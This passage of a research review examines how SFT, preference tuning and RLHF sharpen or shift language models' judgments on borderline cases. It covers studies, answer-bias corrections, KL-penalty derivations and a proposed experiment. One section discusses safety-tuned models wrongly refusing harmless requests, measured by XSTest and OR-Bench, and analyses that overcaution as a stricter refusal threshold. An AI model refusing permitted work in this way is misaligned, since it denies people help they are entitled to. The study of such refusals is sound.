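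For inference, SimBench includes 500 items from ChaosNLI. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a larger recent test, gave 32 models 3,000 ChaosNLI items, divided about equally between low, medium and high human disagreement. Each model gave one label per item at temperature 0. This design treats the models as a panel of annotators, so any spread in the answers comes from differences between models. It can't show whether a single model was close to undecided, or whether tuning made it more certain.

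Researchers can only make a full comparison when a developer releases both versions. Shapira and colleagues found pairs from 23 model families, including:

- Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google and Qwen from Alibaba
- OLMo from the Allen Institute and SmolLM from Hugging Face
- Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi
- models from DeepSeek

Closed models such as Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini have no public base versions to pair them with.

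Even among open models, the largest new ones don't always have a public base version. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* found that successive generations of Qwen base models predicted people's behaviour better, while the gap between base and tuned versions grew. The best model it tested was Qwen2.5 72B, a base model from an older generation, because Alibaba has not released the larger base models for its latest generations.

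## How tuning changes category judgments and moves boundaries

Few researchers have asked the same model, before and after tuning, whether a borderline case falls under a concept. Most studies of concepts compare tuned models with people or with each other, and they suggest that tuned models give a narrower range of answers than people do. The evidence that tuning moves a concept's boundary is weaker, partly because a preference for the word "no" can look like a boundary shift.

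### Simulated people and their concepts

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether models reproduce stable differences between individuals, not just the variety of answers in a group. They used two tasks with existing human data.

In the first task, people chose which of 88 colours they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", then chose again later. If everyone drew at random from the same set of associations, one person's two choices would differ as much as two people's choices do. The score for a word is the average over people of

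|ΔE_internal − ΔE_population| / √2

where ΔE is how different two colours look, measured within one person's choices and between people. A higher score means that people differ more from each other than from themselves. The average for people was 15.82.

The second task used similarity questions about animals and American politicians, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A statistical model grouped people who seemed to share a concept and estimated the probability that there was more than one group. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

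Murthy and colleagues simulated individuals in two ways. One was to raise the temperature to as much as 2.0. The other was to put a different text before the question for each simulated person, with 150 simulated people for colours and 1,800 for similarity. Some texts were personas that gave an age, race, gender, home town and occupation. Others were controls, either an unrelated Wikipedia sentence or one with its words shuffled.

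No model was as diverse as people on colours. A few matched people on similarity, but none of those were preference-tuned. Preference-tuned models were usually no more diverse than their instruction-tuned counterparts, although Gemma was an exception on colours at raised temperatures. On similarity, preference tuning lowered the estimated probability that there was more than one concept by about 8 percentage points. Unrelated or shuffled sentences in the prompt increased diversity more than personas did.

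Murthy and colleagues compared two kinds of tuned model. They included one base model, Llama 2 7B, but dropped it from both tasks because it gave too many invalid answers. Some of the pairs they compared also differ in more than preference tuning. For example, Zephyr-Mistral and Mistral-Instruct were tuned separately from the same base model.

When judging similarity, the simulated people disagreed with each other at least as often as real people, who agreed about half the time. But the simulated people rarely fell into groups with different concepts. A model could therefore reproduce a 60–40 split on olives without reproducing the differences between people that cause it. The study found a loss of diversity between individuals, but did not test whether category boundaries moved.

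### Naming members of a category

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) included base models. It gave 105 models each of 96 short prompts eight times and required one-word answers. For the prompt "Name a tree", 95% of the answers were "oak".

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with lists that American students had made around 2004. The comparison used only the first item on each student's list. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Less popular answers almost disappeared. For example, 14% of students listed orange first when asked for fruits, compared with 3 of 828 model answers. The procedures differed, since the students expected to list many items and the models gave only one.

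To find out where in training the concentration arises, Parikh ran three open models at every stage, with 20 samples per prompt. The table gives the average entropy of the answers:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

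The largest drop came with SFT in all three. Part of this drop reflects the models learning to answer at all, because Parikh had to sample the base models as plain text continuations. Parikh avoided this problem by comparing the token probabilities of about six popular answers per category. Each base model's top-ranked answer matched the most popular answer among the 105 models in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For the 32B model, SFT left this figure at 68% but raised the most popular answer's share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58, as sharpening would.

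SFT can also make a new answer the most common one. When asked to "pick a word", the 32B base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid replies. After SFT, "serendipity" was its most common answer, given 14% of the time. This fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

Parikh scored the training stages against the other models, not against the students. The results therefore show that SFT makes a model more like other models, but they don't directly show whether it makes the model less like people. Scoring the stages against the student data could test this for the 20 shared categories.

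Naming an example of a category is also different from judging whether something belongs to it. Tomatoes made up 11% of the students' answers for vegetables and 0.2% of the models'. But someone who names a carrot may still agree that a tomato is a vegetable, so the low rate doesn't show that the models would exclude tomatoes.

### Categories inside the network

Shani and colleagues took 1,049 items from three classic studies, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's, and grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. They compared these groups with the human categories rather than asking models whether each item belonged to its category. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement averaged about 0.45 across models for input embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer.

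The embeddings were much worse at showing which members are typical. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category name, then correlated this with people's typicality ratings. With input embeddings, the correlation on McCloskey and Glucksberg's items was 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.08 for the 8B version. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, reached 0.44.

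Neither measure captures a split such as the one over parachutes, because the grouping puts each item in exactly one category and a typicality rating doesn't measure the share of people who say yes. A model might also answer well using information from other layers. The study followed OLMo 7B through 57 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during pretraining. The model reached about 80% of its final agreement with human categories in the first 10% of pretraining, but the study has no matching figures from before and after tuning.

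Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, studied narrower categories, such as types of dog. They asked 365 Italian speakers for examples and compared their answers with those of eight models. At best, 24% of the top five examples matched. The models also had to identify which of two examples came to people's minds more readily. Llama 3.1 70B was right 70% of the time when one example came to mind much more readily than the other, but only 59% when the two were close. So the model had some information about degrees of typicality, though the study doesn't test what tuning contributed.

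### Vague quantifiers

The main counter-evidence comes from words such as "few" and "many". In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) showed 203 people photographs containing 2 to 100 objects and asked them to rate, on a slider, the accuracy of statements such as "There are many horses in the image." Wong and colleagues then tested five models that take both images and text, and concluded that instruction-tuned models generally match people better.

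They first asked each model to describe the amount of the object in the picture and recorded the probability it gave to each statement. The correlations with people's ratings were:

| Model | Instruction-tuned | "few" | "many" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | No | −0.18 | 0.14 |
| InstructBLIP | Yes | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Yes | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Yes | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Molmo | Yes | 0.16 | −0.17 |

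The two LLaVA models did best, but they are not tuned versions of BLIP-2. They use different language models and image encoders, so tuning may not explain their lead. In the closest pair, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the tuned model did slightly better on "few" and worse on "many". Even these two use different language models, with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.

The tuned models also had trouble expressing degrees. When Wong and colleagues asked for a rating from 0 to 100, the LLaVA models and Molmo mostly gave answers near 0 or 100. This resembles sharpening, but tuning may not have caused it. BLIP-2, the untuned model, generally failed to produce a number, so there is no untuned baseline.

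The LLaVA models' treatment of "some" depended on the method. People found "There are some apples" less accurate as the number of apples increased, but when the models gave ratings, they accepted it for almost any number. Wong and colleagues suggest that the models treated "some" as meaning "at least some". If so, the difference comes from ambiguity rather than a new boundary between "some" and "many".

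The dataset is also better suited to measuring average judgments than disagreement. It contains 20,300 ratings of 1,089 pictures, each paired with six statements, so each statement about a picture has about three ratings. The full set is enough to show that "many" becomes more acceptable as the count rises, but three ratings are too few to measure how people split over one picture of 20 horses.

### Boundary shift or answer bias

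A tuned model may also say no to a doubtful case simply because it favours the word "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The models in the research it describes typically answered no both when asked "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and when asked "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", which is inconsistent.

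The same check works for categories. For example, researchers could ask both "Is an olive a fruit?" and the reverse, "Is it wrong to call an olive a fruit?"

| Model | Original question: yes | Reversed question: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 40% |
| Sharpened | 90% | 10% |
| Boundary shifted | 40% | 60% |
| Biased towards "no" | 20% | 10% |

Using only the original question, a researcher would conclude that the model in the last row had moved olives outside the concept of fruit. The reversed question shows otherwise. With L₁ and L₂ as the log-odds of yes for the original and reversed questions:

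- judgment = (L₁ − L₂) / 2
- answer bias = (L₁ + L₂) / 2

For the last row, L₁ is −1.39 and L₂ is −2.20. The judgment is therefore 0.41, or 60% in favour of calling an olive a fruit, the same as in the base model. The answer bias is −1.79, which divides the odds of "yes" by six on either question.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a bias of this kind in moral dilemmas. The first study compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a tuned Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models tended to answer no even when rewording the question had reversed what "no" meant. People's answers were much less sensitive to the wording. The result held in a second study with 474 new participants and in a third that used everyday dilemmas from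 Reddit.

The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. If a model favours inaction whether that means answering "yes" or "no", the set of actions it endorses has changed, so this omission bias is closer to a boundary shift than a preference for "no" is.

Cheung and colleagues' last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which was further trained on psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat model showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur did not. This is direct evidence that chatbot tuning can cause both an answer bias and a change in which actions a model endorses. Centaur's result suggests that further training doesn't necessarily have these effects. But the evidence comes from one model family and concerns what someone should do, rather than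 whether a concept applies.

A preference for "no" also appears outside moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, as people sometimes do in surveys. The models tended to answer "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing the neutral options A and B with yes and no increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could also change models' moral judgments.

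### Different kinds of answer bias

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several causes of bias that a simple reversal cannot distinguish. A model may favour a particular word, the option printed first, a particular letter, or the affirmative answer regardless of its label. Huang varied these independently in 1.35 million trials, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The effect scale runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

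With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall bias of −0.91 towards "no", of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no overall bias, at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer. It tended to affirm both that it approved of an action and that it opposed the same action. Replacing "yes" with a letter therefore doesn't remove every bias, and researchers also need to reverse the question.

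Huang models the probability of endorsing a course of action under two opposite wordings as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m) / s))

where θ is the model's view, estimated from separate ratings, m is how far the wording moves the curve, and s is the width of the transition from no to yes. A smaller s makes the curve steeper, as sharpening does. With m = 0.2, the formula gives these probabilities under the two wordings:

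| | Gradual transition (s = 0.5) | Sharp transition (s = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case (θ = 0.5) | 80% and 65% | 100% and 99.8% |
| Borderline case (θ = 0.1) | 65% and 45% | 99.8% and 12% |

Changing the wording barely affects the sharp model's answer to the clear case but reverses its answer to the borderline one. So a tuned model can appear unaffected by wording if researchers test it only on clear cases.

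Huang also had the models state their decisions in free text, without answer options, and used another model to record each decision. These decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the separate ratings. A model can therefore have an answer bias and still judge cases fairly consistently. The study included no base models, so it can't show which of these biases tuning introduced.

### Biases in choice and reasoning

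Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, examined three other biases in models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families. They found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models, including Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct and GPT-4. The three biases differ in how they relate to a boundary shift:

- The decoy effect occurs when adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option more popular. This is a change in preference caused by context, not a boundary shift.
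- The certainty effect is a tendency to give extra weight to a guaranteed outcome. It also concerns preferences rather than concepts.
- Belief bias is a tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. It is the closest of the three to a boundary shift, because it changes which arguments count as valid. But formal validity has a correct answer, so accepting an invalid argument is an error rather than another way of drawing a vague boundary.

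*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a later study, casts some doubt on the claim that tuning creates such biases. It tuned models on different instruction datasets and compared their patterns of bias. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns than models tuned on the same instruction data. Repeating the tuning with different random seeds changed the size of the biases somewhat, but not their average direction.

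The two findings are compatible if pretraining largely determines which biases a model has and tuning changes their strength. For borderline cases, a difference between two tuned models with different base models is therefore weak evidence of what tuning does. Even with the same base model, a small difference could come from the random seed.

### Refusals and the concept of harm

Safety tuning could plausibly shift a boundary, because it trains a model to refuse harmful requests. If the model also refuses harmless ones, its concept of harm may have become too wide. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) tests for these mistaken refusals with 250 safe prompts, plus 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. OR-Bench, a later test, has tens of thousands of prompts that models may wrongly refuse.

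However, a refusal doesn't show how the model classifies the request. A model that gives a request a 10% chance of being harmful will answer if its threshold for refusing is 50%, but refuse if the threshold is 5%. Lowering the threshold therefore produces more refusals without changing the model's concept of harm. "Kill" is also ambiguous rather than vague, so a model that refuses to explain how to kill a program may have confused two senses of the word.

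To test whether tuning widened the model's concept of harm, researchers would have to ask it separately whether each request is harmful, in both the original and reversed wording. The requests should include some that divide people, such as how to open a neighbour's lock when the neighbour may have given permission. Refusals are hard to measure in base models, but these models can still classify requests. If the tuned model refused more requests without calling more of them harmful, tuning would have made its refusal policy stricter without moving the boundary of the concept.

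### The missing experiment

To answer these questions, researchers would need to give an open model a yes-or-no test of category membership at every training stage, using items for which they know how people's answers split. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its intermediate versions are public. Researchers could use the 192 items that Hampton, Dubois and Yeh compiled. They would need at least 100 new human answers per item, with some people answering the reversed question. They should also add newly written items, in case the old ones were in the training data.

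Each model would answer every item in both wordings and both option orders, once with yes and no and once with neutral letters. That makes eight prompts per item, or 16 if half use plain text and half use the chat template. For the 192 items, each version of the model would need 3,072 prompts. Six versions would cover the main stages:

1. The model after the main run of pretraining, before the extra 100 billion tokens that include assistant-style text
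2. The finished base model
3. The model after SFT
4. The model after DPO
5. The model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards
6. A version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning

The first two would show whether assistant-style text had already changed the base model. The last would show whether reinforcement learning changes category judgments without SFT.

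Researchers would calculate the judgment and the answer bias for each item, then compare the judgments with people's by slope and intercept. The results would distinguish the possible changes:

| Change between stages | Slope | Intercept | Answer bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | Rises | Stays near 0 | Unchanged |
| General boundary shift | Unchanged | Moves | Unchanged |
| Shift on particular items | May change little | May change little | Unchanged |
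| Preference for "no" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Becomes more negative |

Shifts on particular items would appear in the residuals. With 192 items, the test could also detect small general shifts. The intercept's standard error was 0.34 in the five-fruit example. If the 192 items were independent and just as scattered, it would fall to about 0.34 × √(5/192) = 0.055. A general shift that moved an item from 50% to 53% yes would then be about twice the standard error.

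Adding words with a numerical scale would be useful. For example, asking whether men of different heights are tall would locate the boundary in centimetres and show how wide the transition is. To separate the effect of tuning from chance, researchers would also have to repeat at least the SFT stage with several random seeds and test a second family of models.

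## How pretraining produces spread and tuning narrows it

At every stage of training, developers adjust a network's parameters to minimize or maximize some quantity. For a question that divides people, that quantity determines which split between yes and no is best for the model to produce. In pretraining, the best split is the one in the training text. In tuning, it is often more one-sided, and with reinforcement learning it can be close to 100% for one answer even when the people who supplied the data were split 60–40.

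### Why next-token training keeps a split

Suppose that the olive question appears many times in the training text, and that the next word is "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. If a model gives yes a probability of q and no the rest, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 × ln q − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6. Moving away from 60% in either direction raises the loss:

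| Probability of yes | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.984 |
| 99% | 1.848 |
| 100% | infinite |

The average is so high at 99% because the next word is still "no" 40% of the time.

The result holds for any number of answers. The average loss, called the cross-entropy, equals the entropy of the text plus the divergence D_KL(P ‖ Q), where P is the distribution of continuations in the text and Q is the model's. Training can't change the entropy of the text, so the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero and Q matches P. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, treat this as a drawback because it forces a model to put some probability on every training sample, however poor. For borderline cases, the same requirement also keeps some probability on the minority answer.

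In practice, the exact question may appear only a few times in the training data, so the model must generalise from similar passages. Its spread can then come from uncertainty about what kind of text it is continuing. Suppose writers of botany quizzes always answer yes and writers of cookery pages always answer no. If the prompt doesn't indicate the source, the model will divide its probability between yes and no, even though none of the writers had any doubt. A 60–40 split in a base model therefore doesn't prove disagreement about the concept.

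### Writers and documents, not respondents

Even a base model that matched its training text perfectly could differ from a survey. A survey counts each respondent once, but training text gives more weight to people who write a lot or whom others copy, and none to people who write nothing. Training text also leaves out much of what everyone takes for granted. Few people write that a plum is a fruit, while quiz writers often bring up tomatoes and olives.

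*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers more closely resemble public opinion or the text they were trained on. The researchers used 32 US Supreme Court cases on which between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had given their opinion. In one, 53.6% agreed with the court that states can't ban religious gatherings during a pandemic. The researchers searched five pretraining collections by keyword and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the ruling. They then sampled 30 replies per case from each of eight models. The models' answers closely followed the leanings of the training documents but showed no strong correlation with public opinion.

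All eight models were tuned, and only the two OLMo models had trained on the exact collection the researchers searched. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) also covers base models, and found that the political skew of pretraining text correlates strongly with the stance of most of them. Both studies concern which side a model takes on average, not how widely its answers spread, but they support the view that a base model starts from a population of documents.

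### Individual and majority labels

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so its effect on a split depends on the replies that developers train on. Suppose a developer asks 100 people the olive question and turns their answers into 100 training examples:

| Labels in the 100 examples | Yes | No | Probability of yes with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answer | 60 | 40 | 60% |
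| The majority's answer, every time | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The developer asks the same people and uses the same training method in both rows. Replacing these people's answers with the majority answer is enough to remove the split.

The effect is weaker when each item has only a few labels. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to each item in a large set, and the model can't tell the items apart. As calculated earlier, yes wins the vote on 65% of the items with three people per item, 68% with five and about 98% with 100. These are also the best probabilities for a model trained on the majority answers to give yes. A developer who collects more labels per item but keeps only the majority answer therefore makes the sharpening worse.

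Most demonstrations used to tune assistants have one reply per prompt. If many people write the replies, they can preserve the split in people's opinions on average, even though no single prompt shows it. But if another model writes the replies and 95% of them are "yes", the tuned model minimizes its loss by giving "yes" a 95% probability, regardless of how people are split.

Selecting the best replies for training also narrows the spread of answers. Suppose a model says yes 60% of the time and most raters prefer yes. The model writes two replies to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one most raters prefer. Both replies are yes 36% of the time. They disagree 48% of the time, and the developer then keeps the yes, so yes makes up 84% of the training data. With four replies per prompt, it makes up 97%.

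### Rewarding one answer at a time

Cross-entropy scores the probabilities that a model assigns. Reinforcement learning scores the answers that it samples, and this changes which split is best. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 when its answer agrees with that of a randomly chosen person, and 0 otherwise. If it says yes with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

If 60% of people say yes in a given case, a model that also says yes 60% of the time agrees with a randomly chosen person 52% of the time, while a model that always says yes agrees 60% of the time. When the reward is this rate of agreement, it changes linearly with q, the model's probability of saying yes, so always giving the majority answer earns the most reward unless people are split exactly in half. This is true even if the sample of people is perfectly representative and the reward has no errors.

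RLHF also penalises moving away from the reference model. Written out for a single prompt, the objective to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sums run over the possible answers y. The best policy follows in three steps:

1. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so subtract λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a constant still to be found.
2. Set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, which gives r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0.
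3. Solve for π(y). The terms that don't depend on y combine into one constant, Z, which makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a similar derivation and notes that J is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Dividing the formula for yes by the formula for no removes Z:

π*(yes) / π*(no) = π_ref(yes) / π_ref(no) × exp((r(yes) − r(no)) / β)

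The rewards come from the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning comparisons into scores. It assumes that the probability that a rater prefers yes to no is

P(yes preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(yes) − r(no))))

If 60% of raters prefer yes, the reward gap between yes and no must be ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. When the reference model also says yes 60% of the time, the odds of yes in the best policy are 1.5 × 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, the odds are 2.25, or about 69% yes. At β = 0.1, they are 1.5^11 ≈ 86.5, or about 99% yes.

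Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use an even closer split, with 51% of raters on one side. They point out that without any penalty, the best policy always gives the majority's answer, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The table applies the formula to both cases, with a reference model that matches the raters:

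| β | Raters split 60–40 | Raters split 51–49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% yes | 52% yes |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 61% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In the paper's example, 80% of raters prefer one answer. At β = 0.1, a model that started evenly divided ends up giving that answer 99.9999% of the time.

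Under the formula, tuning adds the reward gap divided by β to the reference model's log-odds. If both the reference model and the raters match people on every item, the result is pure sharpening, with the tuned model's log-odds equal to (1 + 1/β) times people's. A fit of the model's log-odds against people's would then have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 2 at β = 1, or 11 at β = 0.1.

A small β can also produce a boundary shift if the raters differ slightly from the reference model. Suppose the reference model still says yes to the olive 60% of the time but only 45% of raters prefer yes. At β = 1, the best policy says yes 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, it says yes only 17% of the time, so the small majority of raters who prefer no has moved olives outside the concept.

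### Whether the penalty causes or limits the collapse

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward pushes the model towards collapse and that the penalty only opposes this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents the penalty as a guarantee against collapse, because the best policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference model does.

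The formula is consistent with all three, because they concern different things. Without a penalty, the minority answer disappears completely, so maximising reward is the source of the pressure. Any penalty keeps the answer above zero, but a probability of 0.0001% makes little practical difference. What Slocum and colleagues object to is that β controls two things at once. The KL penalty is equal to

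D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The first term is the cross-entropy, which keeps the model's answers likely under the reference model, and the second is the entropy of the model's answers, which keeps them varied. A developer who lowers β to let the model change also lowers the weight on variety. If the reference model is evenly split, β = 1 would reproduce the raters' 60–40 split exactly, but it would also keep the model close to the reference in every other respect.

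As Slocum and colleagues acknowledge, overweighting the majority can be useful if raters disagree because some of them made mistakes, since sharpening then works like a majority vote and removes the noise. This applies to arithmetic but not to olives, where the 40% who say no have not made a mistake.

These figures describe the end point of perfect training, which real models usually don't reach. Developers often stop training early, but Xiao and colleagues note that this can't remove the bias entirely, because training still moves the model towards the same end point. The calculation also assumes that raters compare a yes with a no. Few real comparisons concern borderline cases, so most changes in a model's category judgments probably carry over from other preferences, such as a preference for confident replies.

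### How preference data lose disagreement

The reward gap of 0.405 is correct only if the reward model learns that raters split 60–40. Learning this split is often difficult because, according to Xu, Santosh and Plank, major public preference datasets either have one annotator per comparison or reduce several annotators' choices to a single label.

When one annotator labels each comparison, about 60% of the labels across many similar pairs will still favour yes, and a reward model can learn the right gap from them. Majority labels remove that information. If every label for a kind of pair favours yes, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite gap, and only the limits of training keep it finite. A small β then magnifies a gap that was already too large.

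Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often annotators disagree, using the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously come with only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The original version of HelpSteer2 had excluded pairs with high disagreement.

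They then trained reward models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's label. One type of model predicted a helpfulness score for each reply on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. When it learned from combined labels, the average gap between its scores for the two replies was:

| How annotators judged the pair | Gap in predicted scores |
|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
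| Annotators strongly preferred opposite replies | 1.34 |
| Most saw a tie | 0.86 |

With a good reward model, the gap in the second row would be small, like the gap for ties, but it is closer to the gap for pairs that annotators agreed on. A model trained against these scores would have almost as strong an incentive to take one side on a divisive question as on an uncontroversial one.

Training on individual labels helped only partly. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, a Bradley–Terry model gave the reply it scored higher a 79% chance of winning when trained on majority labels and 67% when trained on all the labels. These chances correspond to reward gaps of 1.32 and 0.71. But Zhang and colleagues found that even models trained on all the labels favored one reply about as strongly on divisive pairs as on other pairs. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.71 is still enough to turn an even split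 between two replies into 99.9% to 0.1%.

Much of the disagreement in these datasets was about features such as length, not what the replies claimed. Length was the most common factor in the samples that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, and it played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Keeping every annotator's label would therefore preserve variety in style more than it would preserve a split over olives, unless developers also collected comparisons about borderline cases.

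### Mode-seeking or a narrow target

Hu and colleagues offer a different explanation for why tuning hurts on questions that divide people, based on the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining minimises D_KL(P ‖ Q), an average over the text. This is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the text, so the model must give some probability to everything that does, which they call "mass-covering". RLHF minimises a divergence in the other direction, D_KL(Q ‖ target), an average over the model's own answers. Leaving out an answer that the target contains is penalised much less, so on this view the model puts most of its probability on one high-reward answer and little on the others, which they call "mode-seeking".

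*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explanation applies to models that are too simple to match the target, but not to language models. A bell curve, for example, has only one peak. If the target has two, minimising the mode-seeking divergence puts the curve on one of them, while minimising the mass-covering divergence stretches it over both. But a language model can divide its probability between yes and no in any proportion, so both divergences are zero at the same point, where the model matches the target. If the target were 60–40, perfect training with either divergence would give 60–40.

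GX-Chen and colleagues therefore locate the collapse in the target itself, which is the best policy π* derived above. For the olive question at β = 0.1, the target is already 98.9% yes, and a model that reaches it has not failed to cover anything. They draw out several consequences from the ratio of two answers' probabilities:

- If the reference model considers two answers equally likely, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes one of them more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value.
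- If two answers earn the same reward, their ratio stays exactly as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β.
- If the less likely answer earns more, lowering β eventually makes it the favourite. In one simulation, they predicted that this would happen at β = 0.132, and the favourite did change between 0.15 and 0.10.

The last of these is the same mechanism as the boundary shift caused by a few more raters preferring no.

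GX-Chen and colleagues also show that reversing the direction of the penalty doesn't guarantee diversity. With D_KL(π_ref ‖ π) as the penalty, the best policy is

π*(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the olive question, with a reference of 60–40 and a reward gap of 0.405, the two penalties give:

| β | Usual penalty, D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Reversed penalty, D_KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
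|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2% yes | 68.7% yes |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 91.5% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 99.0% |

Both columns approach 100%, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue. But at β = 0.1 the reversed penalty leaves "no" with 8.5% instead of 1.1%, so the choice of divergence affects how much of that answer remains. This gives some support to Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who keep the mode-seeking explanation for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and propose other divergences as a remedy.

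Hu and colleagues describe their results as strong support for the mode-seeking explanation. But a narrow target would also make tuned models do worse where people disagree, so the results fit both explanations. An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues comes closer to distinguishing between them. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. In all but one run with the standard method, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. When they adjusted the rewards so that the target was evenly divided, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often. The usual mode-seeking penalty therefore allows a wide spread when the target has one.

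The theory also does not fully explain the standard runs. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it would give a single number only if the base model almost never produced the other. The theory cannot explain a run that settles on 2 either. Chance probably plays a part. If a model happens to sample one number more often early in training, it earns more reward for that number and samples it even more.

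Neither explanation applies to SFT, which uses the same mass-covering loss as pretraining. If SFT narrows a model's answers, that is probably because the replies in its training data vary little.

### Which stage narrows the answers

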